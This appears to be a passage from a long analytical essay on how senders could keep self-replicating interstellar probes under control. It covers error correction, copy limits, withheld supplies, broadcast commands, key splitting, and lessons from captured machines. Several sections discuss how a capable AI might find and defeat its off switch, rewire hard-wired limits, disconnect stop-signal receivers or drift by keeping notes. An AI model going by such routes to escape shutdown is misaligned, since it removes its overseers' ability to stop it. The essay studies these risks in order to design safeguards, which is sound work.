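Few of these faulty descriptions would be dangerous, but the machines have to repeat the vote in every generation, or the errors will accumulate. Ellery and Eiben suggest keeping five copies, like the five computers on the Space Shuttle.

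Voting takes three times the memory, because it needs three copies of the data. Error-correcting codes can fix errors with less. A Hamming code, one of the simplest, adds three check bits to every four bits of data. Each check bit records whether a particular group of three data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. If a single bit is wrong, the combination of failed checks identifies it, and the machine can flip it back.

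Spacecraft commonly use a Reed-Solomon code, which adds 32 check bytes to every 223 bytes of data. It uses only 14 percent more memory and can repair up to 16 wrong bytes in each block. A byte counts as one error however many of its bits are wrong, so the code works well when a particle damages several neighbouring bits.

An error-detecting code is a second safeguard, because it can catch damage too extensive to repair. Wiley proposes a checksum, a number calculated from the whole description and stored with it. Before a new machine starts up, it recalculates the number and shuts down if the result doesn't match. A random change has about one chance in 4 billion of getting past a 32-bit checksum, and one in 10⁷⁷ of getting past a 256-bit one. The parent should run the check too, since the damage might be in the part of the description that tells the offspring how to check itself.

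The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology nonprofit, proposed a way to make copying errors fatal without a separate check. Its voluntary guidelines for developers of molecular machines recommend that a replicator carrying its own description should encrypt it, so that any copying error scrambles it. One wrong bit in an unencrypted description might change a limit from 24 to 56 and leave everything else working. With suitable encryption, the same error would make the decrypted instructions meaningless, and the machine could build nothing.

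To serve the guidelines' purpose, a cipher must mix the whole description together. Some ciphers encrypt each bit separately, so one wrong bit in storage becomes one wrong bit in the decrypted instructions. The widely used cipher AES scrambles blocks of 128 bits, so an error in one block could still leave the rest of the design usable.

Such a method also has to work alongside error correction. At an error rate of 10⁻⁹, each copy of Freitas's description would have about 9,000 wrong bits, and if any one of them were fatal, no seed would reproduce. The machine would therefore repair the encrypted data before decrypting it, and decryption would ruin only copies with errors that the repair had missed. Encryption doesn't help with errors that occur after decryption, while the machine is reading the instructions.

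None of these methods checks the machinery itself. Freitas and Merkle quote a warning from the nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix that a badly made robot arm might tend to build other arms with the same defect. A checksum would not detect the defect, because the blueprint would be unchanged. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compared the problem to prion diseases, in which a misfolded protein makes other proteins misfold without any change to the DNA.

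Ellery argued in 2025 that precise measurement and calibration would keep manufacturing accurate over generations. That works only if the measuring instruments don't inherit the errors they are meant to detect. A seed could reduce this risk by taking some of its standards from nature, such as the wavelength of light that a particular atom emits, which is the same at every star.

### When the checking parts are faulty too

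The circuits that count the votes and calculate the checksums can also fail. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (Norton, 2026) studies a self-copying system in which every part is unreliable, including the parts that correct errors.

The system is a simulated network of simple units. Each unit adds up its inputs and switches on if the total reaches a threshold. The network contains a small computer that reproduces by von Neumann's method. One generation takes about 96 billion steps. Norton proved that every generation is exact when there is no noise, and verified the proof in Rocq, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

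The totals are always whole numbers and the switching point lies halfway between two of them, so noise smaller than one half can't change what a unit does. Norton calculated that if every total is subject to random noise that follows a bell curve, a complete generation has a better than 99.9 percent chance of running without error when the standard deviation of the noise is at most 0.050. If the network has three copies of each unit, and every unit reads all three copies of each of its inputs, that limit rises to 0.148. With five copies it is 0.247. Each unit counts the votes as it adds up its inputs, so the network has no separate circuit for this.

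For the Galaxy, the same formula shows that noise in the threefold version would have to stay below about 0.12, instead of 0.148, to keep the chance of any error in 282 billion generations under 1 percent. This limit is only slightly lower because large deviations are already extremely rare on a bell curve, and a small reduction in noise makes them far rarer, though faults in real hardware may not follow a bell curve.

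Extra copies help only if the computer's units are reliable enough. Norton also considered units that sometimes give the wrong output whatever their inputs, which is how von Neumann modelled unreliable parts. If each unit fails this way less than about 0.07 percent of the time, adding copies can make the computer as reliable as the designer likes. Above about 0.2 percent, adding copies makes some units almost certain to fail. The weak points are units that read 256 inputs, because a few wrong inputs among so many are enough to switch them on by mistake. Splitting them into smaller units with eight inputs each would raise the safe failure rate from 0.07 to 2.3 percent.

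These results suggest that copying information accurately enough is feasible if the parts are good enough to begin with. They don't show that a factory could copy itself accurately enough, because Norton's network copies data inside a simulation and never has to refine metal or make a bearing. His probabilities also assume that faults are independent, so they don't cover events such as a radiation storm that damages all three copies at once.

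### Fixing the weights

An AI that learns can change even after it has been copied perfectly. Ellery and Eiben would prevent this by training the machine's neural networks beforehand and printing them as circuits with fixed weights. They have shown that this works on a very small scale, using a circuit of two artificial neurons to steer a desktop robot around obstacles. They would also let replicators receive messages but not send them to one another, so the machines couldn't pool their computing power.

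The two authors point out that fixing the weights is difficult because no two printed analogue circuits come out quite the same, so each needs small adjustments to its weights before it works properly. Circuitry that can make those adjustments could also be used for learning, and the two authors don't settle how to allow the adjustments without the learning.

Fixed weights are also a weaker barrier for the kind of AI that a seed would probably carry. Today's language models normally run with fixed weights, but they can learn new tasks from the text they are working on and save notes to read later. An AI that kept notes for 500 years might end up behaving very differently even if its weights never changed. The sender could have its memory wiped regularly, but then it would manage a factory poorly because it would keep forgetting what it was building.

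Ellery and Eiben doubt that anyone could fully control a machine that learns or evolves, and say that partial control is more dangerous than none because it gives an illusion of control. That warning seems too strong for copying errors, since halving the failure rate halves the expected number of runaways. It is fairer for learning, because nobody can calculate a failure rate there.

### Whether errors would stop a runaway anyway

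A sender might not need a copy counter if copying errors eventually destroyed every line of probes. Kowald (2015), in *Why Is There No Von Neumann Probe On Ceres?*, calls this an error catastrophe. He assumes only that resources and lifespans are finite, and concludes that the optimal probe design always leads to an error catastrophe. Each civilisation would then have only a small sphere of probes around it.

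A simple calculation, which is not Kowald's model, shows how copying errors can compound from one generation to the next. Suppose that 1 percent of an offspring's parts come out faulty even when its parent is perfect. If every 10 faulty parts in the parent cause 5 more in the offspring, the share of faulty parts levels off at 2 percent. If they cause 12, the share keeps growing, and by the 17th generation every part is faulty.

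Ellery replied in 2025 that error correction and a generation limit would remove the problem, but he gave no calculation. He is probably right about the description, but it is less certain that he is right about physical parts, for the reason Phoenix gave. The generation limit helps with the parts, since errors that grow slowly may not matter within 24 rounds. An error catastrophe would be a poor safeguard anyway, because the sender lives inside the small sphere and the same errors could disable the counters long before they disabled the probes.

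Mutant probes that eat other probes would be no more dependable. In *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, Forgan (2019) thought such predators plausible because taking another probe apart may be the easiest way to get materials. He simulated 500 stars, with probes travelling between neighbouring ones. At each star, prey multiply until they near the maximum number the star can support, while predators multiply by eating prey and die out without them.

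In Forgan's basic case, each star could support 20,000 prey, but the predators eventually hold them to about 1,000. This 95 percent reduction still leaves a large population around every star. When the probes rarely travel, the whole network takes 200 to 400 million years to settle.

Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, found a flaw in this model. Mutant probes that prey on the originals could still mine asteroids if they ran out of prey, whereas foxes starve without rabbits. When the model let the predators use raw material as well as prey, the original probes died out and the mutants grew exponentially, about as fast as the originals would have without them, so predators would not stop runaway growth. The model has no generation limit. Such a limit would cap the mutants too if their counters still worked.

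In the same paper, Chen and colleagues warn against one kind of built-in limit, a kill code that shuts a probe down once it has mutated too far to recognise other probes as its own kind. They argue that this ties feeding to recognition, so one mutation could disrupt both and produce a predator that eats only the original probes. The population would then rise and fall instead of growing exponentially. They count that as a failure because they want the probes to spread, so they advise leaving the kill code out. A sender who fears a runaway more than a failed mission should draw the opposite conclusion, since a population that rises and falls is much less dangerous than one that never stops growing.

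Counters, votes and checksums can protect a seed well against accidents, because random changes rarely defeat several safeguards at once. But a captor who deliberately edits the description can calculate a new checksum to match it, so the one-in-10⁷⁷ odds no longer apply.

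## The case for making replication depend on outside supplies and commands

The sender could build machines that lack something they need to reproduce, and control the supply. A captor can delete a counter by editing the seed's description, but no edit can add a missing raw material to an asteroid. Freitas and Merkle point out that a population of replicators can grow exponentially only while it has plenty of material, energy and information. Withholding any one of these would slow or stop the growth.

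Genetic engineers already make organisms depend on outside supplies. Freitas and Merkle describe a therapeutic gut bacterium whose designers removed its gene for making thymidine, a building block of DNA. The bacterium gets thymidine from the gut and dies within 72 hours if it escapes. Engineers use the word "vitamin" for a part that a replicator needs but can't make. The Foresight Institute's guidelines recommend making replicators depend on vitamins that don't exist in any natural environment.

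### Salt from Earth and metals from the Moon's south pole

Ellery and Eiben gave their planned lunar factory two kill switches of this kind. One is the supply of salt (sodium chloride), which is scarce on the Moon and would come from Earth. The other is a central supply of tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium at the lunar south pole. These metals come from asteroid material, which machines can mine at only a few places on the Moon.

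| Supply withheld | What the factory can't make without it |
|---|---|
| Salt | AlNiCo magnets for motors, light sensors, clear glass, piezoelectric sensors, silicone plastics and oils, binder for lunar soil, drilling mud, fresh electrolyte and anodes for extracting metals |
| Tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium | Ferrite magnets for motors, tool steel, the alloys permalloy and kovar, electron-emitting cathodes, light sensors |

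Little of the salt ends up in the finished machines. The factory uses it to make hydrochloric acid, which breaks lunar minerals down into compounds of aluminium and silicon. It also uses the salt to make calcium chloride, the molten electrolyte in which it separates metals from oxygen. Tungsten and nickel do go into the machines. Ellery and Eiben would build their electronics from vacuum tubes, each with a tungsten cathode, a nickel anode, a nickel grid and kovar wiring, so a factory without tungsten and nickel could make no new electronics.

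Unlike a counter, this kind of limit holds even when faulty machines miscount their copies. The machines can't make tungsten, so the number of new machines can't exceed the stock of the metal divided by the amount each one needs.

Withholding salt works more slowly and less certainly. A factory recycles its salt, so it could keep running for some time after deliveries stopped, and one that had stockpiled salt could supply its offspring. Lunar soil also contains sodium and traces of chlorine, which a factory might learn to concentrate. Or it might redesign its motors to use ferrite magnets, which need cobalt but no salt.

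Both switches also depend on where the machines are. Ellery and Eiben acknowledge that the salt switch wouldn't work on Mars, which has its own salt. They also warn that supply hubs would become bottlenecks as the population grew. If each of the 1.6 million machines in their plan collected metals once a year, a single hub would have to serve one about every 20 seconds.

### Building everything in one place

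Ellery and Eiben also considered denying the machines the means to reproduce. They took the idea from Eiben's EvoSphere, a proposed habitat for evolving robots. The robots' designs could combine and vary freely, but a single production centre would build every new robot. Shutting the centre would end reproduction, though the robots already released would keep working.

The two authors rejected full centralisation as impractical because it gives up most of the benefit of self-replication. If one factory made two machines per round and those machines could not reproduce, there would be 27 machines after 13 rounds instead of 1.6 million. A sender who needs only a few dozen machines might accept that, but may then have little reason to build a replicator.

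The proposed rule that replicators may receive messages but not send them to one another fits well with outside control. A replicator that can only receive messages can still be ordered to stop, but it can't confirm that it has done so. An orbiter could check this on the Moon. At another star, the sender would need some kind of transmitter there to get confirmation, and a machine that can signal home can probably also signal nearby replicators.

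### Machines that hold no plans

Ralph Merkle took the idea of withholding information furthest. His broadcast architecture for molecular manufacturing separates von Neumann's constructor from the computer that directs it. One central computer stores the plans, works out each movement and broadcasts simple instructions to many constructors at once. Freitas and Merkle quote his description of the constructors as "gutless wonders", barely able to follow an order such as moving an arm one nanometre to the left.

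The constructors can multiply if the broadcast includes instructions for building more of them, and they stop working when the broadcast stops. Freitas and Merkle call this arrangement inherently safe, particularly if the central computer is a large machine under human control, because no constructor can work on its own. They compare it to a living cell, in which the nucleus sends instructions to as many as ten million ribosomes, the structures that build proteins.

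The arrangement also prevents copying errors in the description from building up, because no constructor copies a description. The online post *Keeping self-replicating nanobots in check* proposes a similar hierarchy, in which each nanobot can download instructions only from a higher-level machine. Its author later added that checksums and error correction would probably be enough. That is reasonable for accidents, but withholding the plans also limits what someone can learn by stealing a constructor.

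A designer can withhold both parts and instructions from a replicator. Freitas and Merkle describe a scheme called exponential assembly, in which tiny robotic arms build more robotic arms. The arms need ready-made parts, outside power and a stream of control signals, and can't replicate if any of these is missing.

People could direct a lunar factory in much the same way, because a signal takes only about 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return. The 1980 NASA study considered a factory that workers on Earth would operate directly. Space Settlement Progress' *Interview with Mikhail Shubov* describes a more recent plan for a replicating factory guided by people, though it relies on them because full autonomy may be decades away.

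### A machine that can't replicate may still be worth stealing

A machine that needs outside supplies or broadcast commands to replicate can't multiply out of control without them, but it may still be very useful to a captor. The Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* illustrates this with two imaginary nanofactories that can make the same products.

The first takes in simple chemicals such as acetylene, turns them into tiny standard blocks and assembles the blocks into products. The second takes in cassettes of finished blocks and only assembles them, which is perhaps a tenth of the work. It would be fairly easy to make self-replicating, because a machine that only assembles blocks could itself be made of blocks. The first would need about 100 times as much machinery to copy itself.

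A government trying to develop its own nanotechnology would still gain more from capturing the first machine. The first machine can make both the blocks and the second machine, but neither machine can make the first. The post concludes that self-replication is essentially worthless for judging the risk of accidents or abuse.

The argument is convincing about abuse, where the danger depends on what the machine can do that its captor can't, but it goes too far about accidents. The second nanofactory is safe from runaway copying because it needs cassettes that somebody has to supply. A replicator that can copy itself from common rock doesn't depend on a supplier in this way. The risk of runaway copying comes from self-replication combined with high closure.

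A kill switch can prevent runaway replication and still leave a thief most of the seed's value. A seed that lacked only salt would still contain the AI, the designs and nearly all the machinery, and a human captor could buy salt in any grocery shop. The NASA team foresaw a similar problem with a "mule", a factory sold without some software or process that it needs to copy itself. They expected a black market in "bootstrap kits" that would restore the ability to reproduce, and doubted that anyone could hold back the spread of the technology for long.

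### Whether anyone could still pull the plug

In *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the same team asked whether people could switch off a replicating factory once it was running. They began optimistically, proposing both a cap on the number of copies and a signal from Earth, on a special channel, that would cut the power to one factory, a group of factories or all of them. They thought cutting the power would be comparatively easy because a factory generates its power in a few places, whereas a living thing generates energy in every cell.

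The team was less confident about small replicators. They thought that once machines of 100 to 10,000 kg had multiplied, it might become almost physically impossible for people to keep control. Freitas's 443-ton SEED is well above that range, but Ivliev's nominal 10 kg seed is below it. For a population already out of control, the team suggested predator machines, which would also need careful control.

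An intelligent machine would be harder to restrain. The team doubted that hard-wired goals would hold, because clever software can work around them and a machine that repairs itself could rewire its own circuits. Leaving the restraints out of the machine's description would probably not hide them from it, because the computer scientist Richard Laing had shown that a machine could in principle reproduce by inspecting its own body, without starting from a description.

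The team called this the unpluggability problem. They first asked whether an internal off switch could exist that outsiders could use but the machine could never get around. They then asked for the simplest machine that could find such a switch and defeat it, and concluded that it would need at least four abilities:

- forming new concepts;
- inspecting itself;
- writing its own programs;
- rebuilding or rewiring itself, especially if the switch is in the hardware.

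They didn't establish that these four would be enough, but a seed would probably have them all. It has to inspect and rebuild its own equipment to survive for centuries, and an AI able to do original science can form new concepts and write programs.

Withheld supplies are harder to get around than an internal switch. A machine can disconnect the radio that receives the stop signal, but if it is denied tungsten, it has to find another source or invent a substitute, which may take a long time even for a very capable AI.

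The team also wanted the machines to resist corrupting commands, from outside or from other machines. The sender needs this protection against a captor, but a machine that judges which commands are corrupting might also refuse a genuine order to stop.

### When the switch is light-years away

A signal takes about 8.5 years to travel to the nearest star and back, so a runaway factory there would keep growing for at least that long before the sender could stop it.

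How much the delay matters depends on how fast the machines grow. Freitas's factory doubles about every 54 years, so it would grow by only 12 percent in 8.5 years. The NASA team's lunar factory would double in a year, and its population could grow 360-fold over the same 8.5 years. At 100 light-years, a signal's round trip takes 200 years, long enough for Freitas's factory to grow 13-fold and for the faster one to use up all the material within its reach.

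The delay is much worse for a sender who wants to direct the work. A transmitter sending a million bits a second could deliver Freitas's entire 9 × 10¹²-bit description in about 104 days. But unexpected problems keep coming up in mines and furnaces, and each correction from home would take 8.5 years, so a hundred successive corrections would take 850 years.

The sender could put the central computer at the destination, where it would direct simple constructors nearby. A captor would then gain little by stealing a constructor. But the computer would hold the plans and the AI, so everything worth stealing would be in one machine.

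Ellery concluded in 2022 that, of the safeguards he had developed with Eiben, only error correction would suit an interstellar probe. Salt sent at 1 percent of the speed of light would take more than 400 years to reach the nearest star. A hub for scarce metals could exist there only if the seed built and ran it, which would give the seed control of its own kill switch.

He may have dismissed withheld supplies too quickly, because a seed could carry a fixed stock of a vitamin, a component that only the sender can make. Suppose each new seed needs 1 kg of vitamins, and a 443-ton seed sets aside a tenth of its mass for them. It could have at most about 44,000 descendants, and the sender would never have to send a signal. However, the vitamins would have to last for thousands of years, and no descendant could be able to make them. The method also suits only missions that need relatively few seeds.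 A population of 282 billion, which Ellery's copy counter would allow after 24 rounds, would need 282 million tons of vitamins, 26 times the mass of Freitas's fully fuelled starship.

The sender could also broadcast permission to replicate, and the machines would stop copying if it failed to arrive. They would then stop if the sender disappeared or the antenna broke, whereas machines that relied on a stop command would keep copying. Freitas and Merkle report that the Foresight guidelines include dependence on broadcasts, as well as termination dates, which need no signal.

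However, requiring permission works only if the machine checks for it, and a mutation or an edit could remove that check, just as it could remove a copy counter. Merkle's constructors don't have this weakness, because they lack the instructions themselves. The sender could try to get the same effect by encrypting the description and transmitting only the key, which would take a tiny fraction of the bandwidth needed to send the description. But once a machine had decrypted the description, it could keep the result and never need another key.

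### Ivliev's termination authority

Ivliev relies on outside control to distinguish his plan from runaway replication, and writes that the sender "retains termination authority on each node". He doesn't specify who would send the termination command, how a node would recognise it or what would happen if the node didn't respond.

The rest of his design makes such authority harder to exercise. His nodes stay quiet by hibernating for long periods, communicating only occasionally, and acting on their own without powerful continuous signals from home. A hibernating node might therefore miss an order to terminate.

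Distance would also delay any shutdown order. Ivliev counts about 10,000 target systems within 100 light-years. At that density, the billion nodes at the top of his range, each in a separate system, would extend at least 4,600 light-years from home, so an order would take at least 4,600 years to reach the farthest ones. If one node in a million missed the order, a thousand nodes would survive, and 20 doublings would bring them back to a billion.

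Elsewhere he mentions "local audits and termination conditions", which would be more practical. The sender could set the conditions before launch, and the nodes could inspect one another and shut down any that broke the rules. But the sender's authority would then consist only of instructions inside the machines, which would have all the weaknesses of other built-in limits.

Ivliev prefers partial replication but doesn't discuss a problem with using it as a safeguard. A node that can make replacements for all its parts can assemble them into a second node. To prevent that, the sender must include at least one part that the node can't make, and the node will then last only as long as its spares of that part.

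Growth depends on how many working successors each node leaves on average. Any average above one, including Ivliev's two or three, produces exponential growth. With an average of 0.9, each original seed would lead to about 10 nodes, including itself, before its line died out. His 10,000 seeds would therefore lead to about 100,000 nodes in total. A limited stock of vitamins could hold the average below one without any command from home.

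By Ivliev's figures, the sender might not need replication for the nearest stars, because launching one probe a year for 10,000 years would cover all 10,000 systems. Replication would save some of those launches and extend the mission farther out, but it would also create nearly all of the danger. In answering the objection that replicating probes are too dangerous, Ivliev allows for a civilisation that sends only non-replicating ones.

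### What the sender gives up

Engineers who design a replicating factory try to raise its closure, because someone has to deliver every part it can't make. A sender who adds a kill switch of this kind lowers the closure on purpose, which gives the mission another way to fail. If each generation has a 99 percent chance of receiving a vital supply or signal, a line of 24 generations has a 79 percent chance of being completed. With two such dependencies, the chance drops to 62 percent.

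The loss is greatest if the seeds are meant to outlive the sender, as Ivliev's archives are. If they need permission or parts from home, the catastrophe that destroyed the sender would cut them off too. The sender could restrict only copying, so that existing archives could still repair themselves, but the ability to repair every part would bring back the ability to copy. It is therefore very difficult to combine a kill switch with a backup designed to last indefinitely.

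Dependence on outside supplies and commands also creates new targets. An attacker who seized the metal supply at the lunar south pole could decide which of 1.6 million machines reproduced, and one who seized a broadcast transmitter could order every constructor within range to build something else. If the machines were autonomous, the attacker would have to take them over one by one.

Dividing control among several transmitters would reduce this risk. Suppose machines replicate only if at least two of three independent transmitters send permission, and each transmitter works 95 percent of the time. Permission would be available 99.3 percent of the time, more than with a single transmitter, and a captor would have to seize two of them. Requiring all three would be more secure against seizure but would reduce availability to 86 percent. Neither arrangement helps if the three share a flaw that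 lets a captor forge their signals.

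## Whether the limits and secrets survive a human captor

A captor who can't forge the sender's signals can still take a seed and open it. A seed that works without contact with home is hard to protect, for reasons that follow in four steps:

1. To build a copy, the seed has to read its description, and to manage the factory it has to run its AI.
2. If the sender has encrypted the description and the AI's weights, the seed needs the key that decrypts them.
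3. If nobody sends the key later, it has to be on board from the start.
4. Whoever holds the seed may therefore come to hold the designs, the AI and the key to both.

The film industry had this problem with DVDs. Every player had to contain a key that could unlock the discs, and about three years after the first players went on sale, programmers extracted one and published software that used it. Getting a key out of a well-protected chip is much harder, but a state could spend years on a captured seed and would need to succeed only once.

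The seed would probably still need a decryption key on board. Cryptographers know how to compute on data without decrypting it, but the method is very slow, and a robot still needs instructions it can follow. A captor who watches the factory at work can also record each part as the robots make it.

### Checksums and signatures

A checksum detects accidental changes but doesn't stop a captor, who can change the generation limit from 24 to 1,000 and recalculate the checksum to match. The calculation uses no secret, so the seed can't distinguish the captor's change from one made by the sender.

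A digital signature relies on a secret key that stays at home. The sender uses it to sign the description before launch, and the seed carries only the public key that checks the signature. A captor who alters the description can't produce a matching signature, so the seed rejects the altered version. This works well against someone who can only send the seed messages or swap its data stores.

A signature check fails if the captor can replace the seed's public key. The captor could make a new pair of keys, install the public one and sign any description they like with the private one. The seed would then obey the captor and reject the sender's orders as forgeries.

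Designers can make the public key hard to replace by building it permanently into a chip. The captor would then need a new chip, but the seed's description includes instructions for making one. The original seed would not build from an altered design, but a human captor with a chip factory could make the altered chip elsewhere. A signature can therefore protect an existing seed, but it has no effect on machines a captor builds from the stolen designs.

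Signatures also make it harder for a seed to adapt. One signature made before launch covers every exact copy of the description, so no seed has to carry the secret key. But if a seed adapts its furnace design to a new asteroid, the old signature no longer matches. The seed must then either wait for a new signature from home or carry a secret key of its own, which a captor might extract.

### Keeping the key out of reach

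During the voyage, the seed needs only a small program to navigate, listen for messages and maintain itself. The sender can encrypt everything else and keep the key at home. Anyone who stole the seed from the factory, from the launch pad or early in its flight would then be unable to read the encrypted data. Human captors are most likely to strike in this period, so encrypting a dormant seed is probably the most useful of these defences. A 1,000-year rehearsal in the Solar System, as Freitas suggested, would remove much of that protection, because the seed would have to be unlocked and working within human reach.

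When the seed arrives, it could ask for the key by radio. The sender would then have to decide whether the seed was still free. A captor could let the seed make its request as usual, and any photographs or sensor readings it sent as proof would come from hardware under the captor's control. A request and reply would take about 8.5 years from the nearest star, and the exchange would fail if the sender had died out.

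A tamper response could erase the key if it detects someone opening the hardware, but it would have to stay powered for centuries without going off by mistake. With a one-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm each year, a seed would have a 67 percent chance of keeping its key through a 400-year voyage. Raising that to 99 percent would require an average of no more than about one false alarm every 40,000 years.

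A seed also opens its own hardware whenever it makes repairs, so the tamper-response mechanism has to distinguish a repair robot from a thief. Backups add another difficulty, because Freitas's design keeps three of its six memory stores far from the factory. If each store held its own copy of the key, a tamper response at the factory would have to erase the distant copies too.

Replication also gives the captor more attempts at opening a seed. A thief with one protected device gets only one attempt, but a captor with access to many identical seeds can ruin several while learning how the protection works. The seed's description of itself would even include the protection's design, because each seed has to build the same protection into its offspring.

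### Splitting the key among five craft

A sender can avoid putting a whole key on any single craft. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret into shares so that a chosen number of them together reveal it, while a smaller number reveals nothing about it.

Suppose the secret is 7 and the sender wants any three of five craft to be able to recover it. The sender chooses a random curve that has the value 7 at x = 0, such as

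y = 7 + 2x + x²

and gives each craft one point on it. The values at x = 1 to 5 are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Three points are enough to fix a curve of this kind. The first three craft, for example, can recover the secret as 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7.

A captor with only the first two craft knows that the secret equals the third value minus 15, but the third value could be anything, so the secret could be anything too. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps round at a large prime number, so every possible secret remains exactly as likely as it was before the capture.

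If each craft has an independent 0.9 chance of surviving, the chance that at least three of the five survive is

10(0.9)³(0.1)² + 5(0.9)⁴(0.1) + (0.9)⁵ ≈ 0.991

The table compares this with other choices. It assumes the worst case, in which a captor takes every craft that the sender loses.

| Shares needed | Chance the mission can start | Chance the captor gets the key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.99999 | 0.41 |
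| 2 of 5 | 0.9995 | 0.081 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.991 | 0.0086 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.919 | 0.00046 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.590 | 0.00001 |

A single craft carrying the whole key would have a 0.9 chance of starting the mission and a 0.1 chance of exposing the key. The three-of-five split is better on both counts. Its advantage shrinks if the losses aren't independent, for example because the craft travel together or share a flaw that lets a captor into all of them.

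Splitting the key is a good way to protect a fleet in transit, but the protection ends when the craft combine their shares. The seed that starts work then has the whole key, and so does every working copy it makes. If 1,000 working copies each have an independent one-in-1,000 chance of capture, there is a 63 percent chance that someone captures at least one.

### Cryptography that has to last for centuries

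A captor is very unlikely to find a good key by guessing. Someone who tried 10¹⁸ keys a second for 10 billion years would have less than one chance in 10⁴¹ of finding a particular 256-bit key. The greater danger over a 400-year voyage is that somebody finds a flaw in the mathematics.

AI has made that danger more immediate. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always been there. They don't affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers.

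Days earlier, however, Anthropic had published research in which its Claude model found a new approach to the mathematics behind two of those newer standards. According to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*, the result doesn't break either standard in practice, but Anthropic is now somewhat less confident in the standards' mathematics in the long run.

Companies on Earth can replace their cryptography, and both AI developers plan to finish doing so in the first half of 2027. Cryptography built into hardware is harder to replace. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that some hardware for checking signatures may be impossible to update after purchase. A seed already on its way to another star is an extreme case. The sender could let it accept new methods by radio, but a captor who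 had broken the old signature method could then forge the update.

Requiring two signatures that rest on unrelated mathematics would be safer, because a captor would have to break both. If each method had a 10 percent chance of failing during the voyage, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 1 percent. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a cryptographer at MIT, recommends combining systems in a similar way on Earth.

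The encryption on an archive needs to stay secure even longer than signatures do. A signature only has to resist forgery while there are seeds that obey it, but a captor can store an unreadable archive and wait for a better method of attack. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

### What captors learned from three real machines

States have captured one another's machines many times, and some of the results are public. Around 1960, the Soviet Union sent the upper stage of a Lunik, one of its Moon rockets, on tour with an industrial exhibition. *The Kidnapping of the Lunik* (Finer, 1967) gives an inspection team member's account of how the CIA borrowed it for a night without the Soviets noticing.

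American intelligence officers had spent 24 hours with the Lunik at an earlier stop. They found it was a real production model without its engine and most of its electronics, and they took measurements to estimate its performance. When the exhibition left another city, the CIA diverted the truck carrying the Lunik to a rented salvage yard. Four specialists worked on it from about 7:30 in the evening until 4:00 in the morning. To reach one compartment, they had to cut a wire with a stamped Soviet seal, and CIA colleagues made a duplicate seal that night. The Lunik was back at the rail yard when the Soviet checker arrived at 7:00.

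Analysts used the factory markings to identify the probable manufacturer, three suppliers of electrical parts and the component numbering system. They also learned that this was the fifth unit built. The Soviets had protected their most valuable technology by leaving it out, which a sender can't do with a seed that has to work. The Soviet seal failed because the CIA could copy it. If a captor secretly copied the key shares from three of five craft, all five could fly on and start the mission while the captor kept the key.

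In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft over the South China Sea, and the damaged EP-3 landed on the Chinese island of Hainan about 40 minutes later. The Intercept's *Burn After Reading* (2017) describes the crew tearing up papers by hand, stamping on laptops and hitting equipment with a heavy briefcase, because the fire axe was too blunt and short to be much use. They threw some of the secret material into the sea, but 16 cryptographic keys and a large signal-processing computer were still on board when they landed.

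A damage assessment by the US Navy and NSA found that the outcome depended on what the designers had expected. The designers of the cipher machines had assumed that an enemy would eventually get one, so a captured machine couldn't decrypt American messages without the current key. The military replaced all but one of the exposed keys within 15 hours, and the investigators rated this damage as low. The equipment for intercepting other countries' signals had no such protection, because its designers had relied on crews to destroy it in time. The investigators rated the damage to tactical intelligence-gathering as medium, meaning significant but recoverable with a concerted effort.

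A sender should follow the example of the cipher machines, but their safety depended on replacing keys quickly. The one key that wasn't replaced quickly was used to authenticate GPS signals. It had 250,000 users, and replacing it took nearly two weeks. Replacing the keys of seeds at other stars would take years. The investigators also criticised the crew for carrying nearly a month's worth of future keys that the flight didn't need, but a seed that can't get new keys from home has to carry all its future ones.

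The full damage from a leak can also remain unknown for years. In 2010 the journalist Seymour Hersh reported that American officials had come to think the EP-3 losses were much worse than they first believed. The Intercept points out that he didn't explain what connected the later evidence to the aircraft.

The third machine was an RQ-170, an American stealth drone that came down in Iran in December 2011. An Iranian engineer claimed that Iran had misled its navigation system, but The Aviationist (2026) notes that the drone may have malfunctioned. Iran released video from the drone's camera in 2013, displayed a copy in 2014 and showed an armed version in 2016.

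Sources disagree about how good the copies were. In USNI News' *Iranian Copy of U.S. Unmanned Stealth Aircraft is a Fake*, industry sources dismissed them as cheap mock-ups. Israel shot one down in 2018, so at least some could fly. An Israeli air force general told Defense News (2018) and other reporters that Iran had "more or less duplicated" the original, though he declined to say how good the copy was. A copy that looks like the original and flies may still be easier to detect on radar.

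Ynet's *Iran’s ‘mini B-2’* reports that Iran has built only about 50 of one armed stealth drone model since 2017, with an engine based on a Czech design, and has rarely used its stealth drones in combat. Capturing the RQ-170 gave Iran an example to study, but Iran still had to find engines, materials and a way to manufacture the aircraft. A seed would carry instructions for building copies of itself, so a captor with comparable industry would probably get much more from it than Iran got from the drone.

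### What a captor could do with the AI

A captor who has the weights can run as many copies of the AI as their computers can handle. The copies could design weapons, run factories or do research, and the captor would not have had to pay for training, which costs billions of dollars for today's most powerful models. Any monitoring the sender does on its own servers would not cover these copies.

Stealing the AI's weights before launch might be easier than capturing a seed. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report, describes security assessments that rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. A company at that level can withstand ordinary cyberattacks but is vulnerable to espionage by capable states. If senders protected a seed's AI no better, encrypting the copy on the spacecraft would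 matter less, because a state could steal the original.

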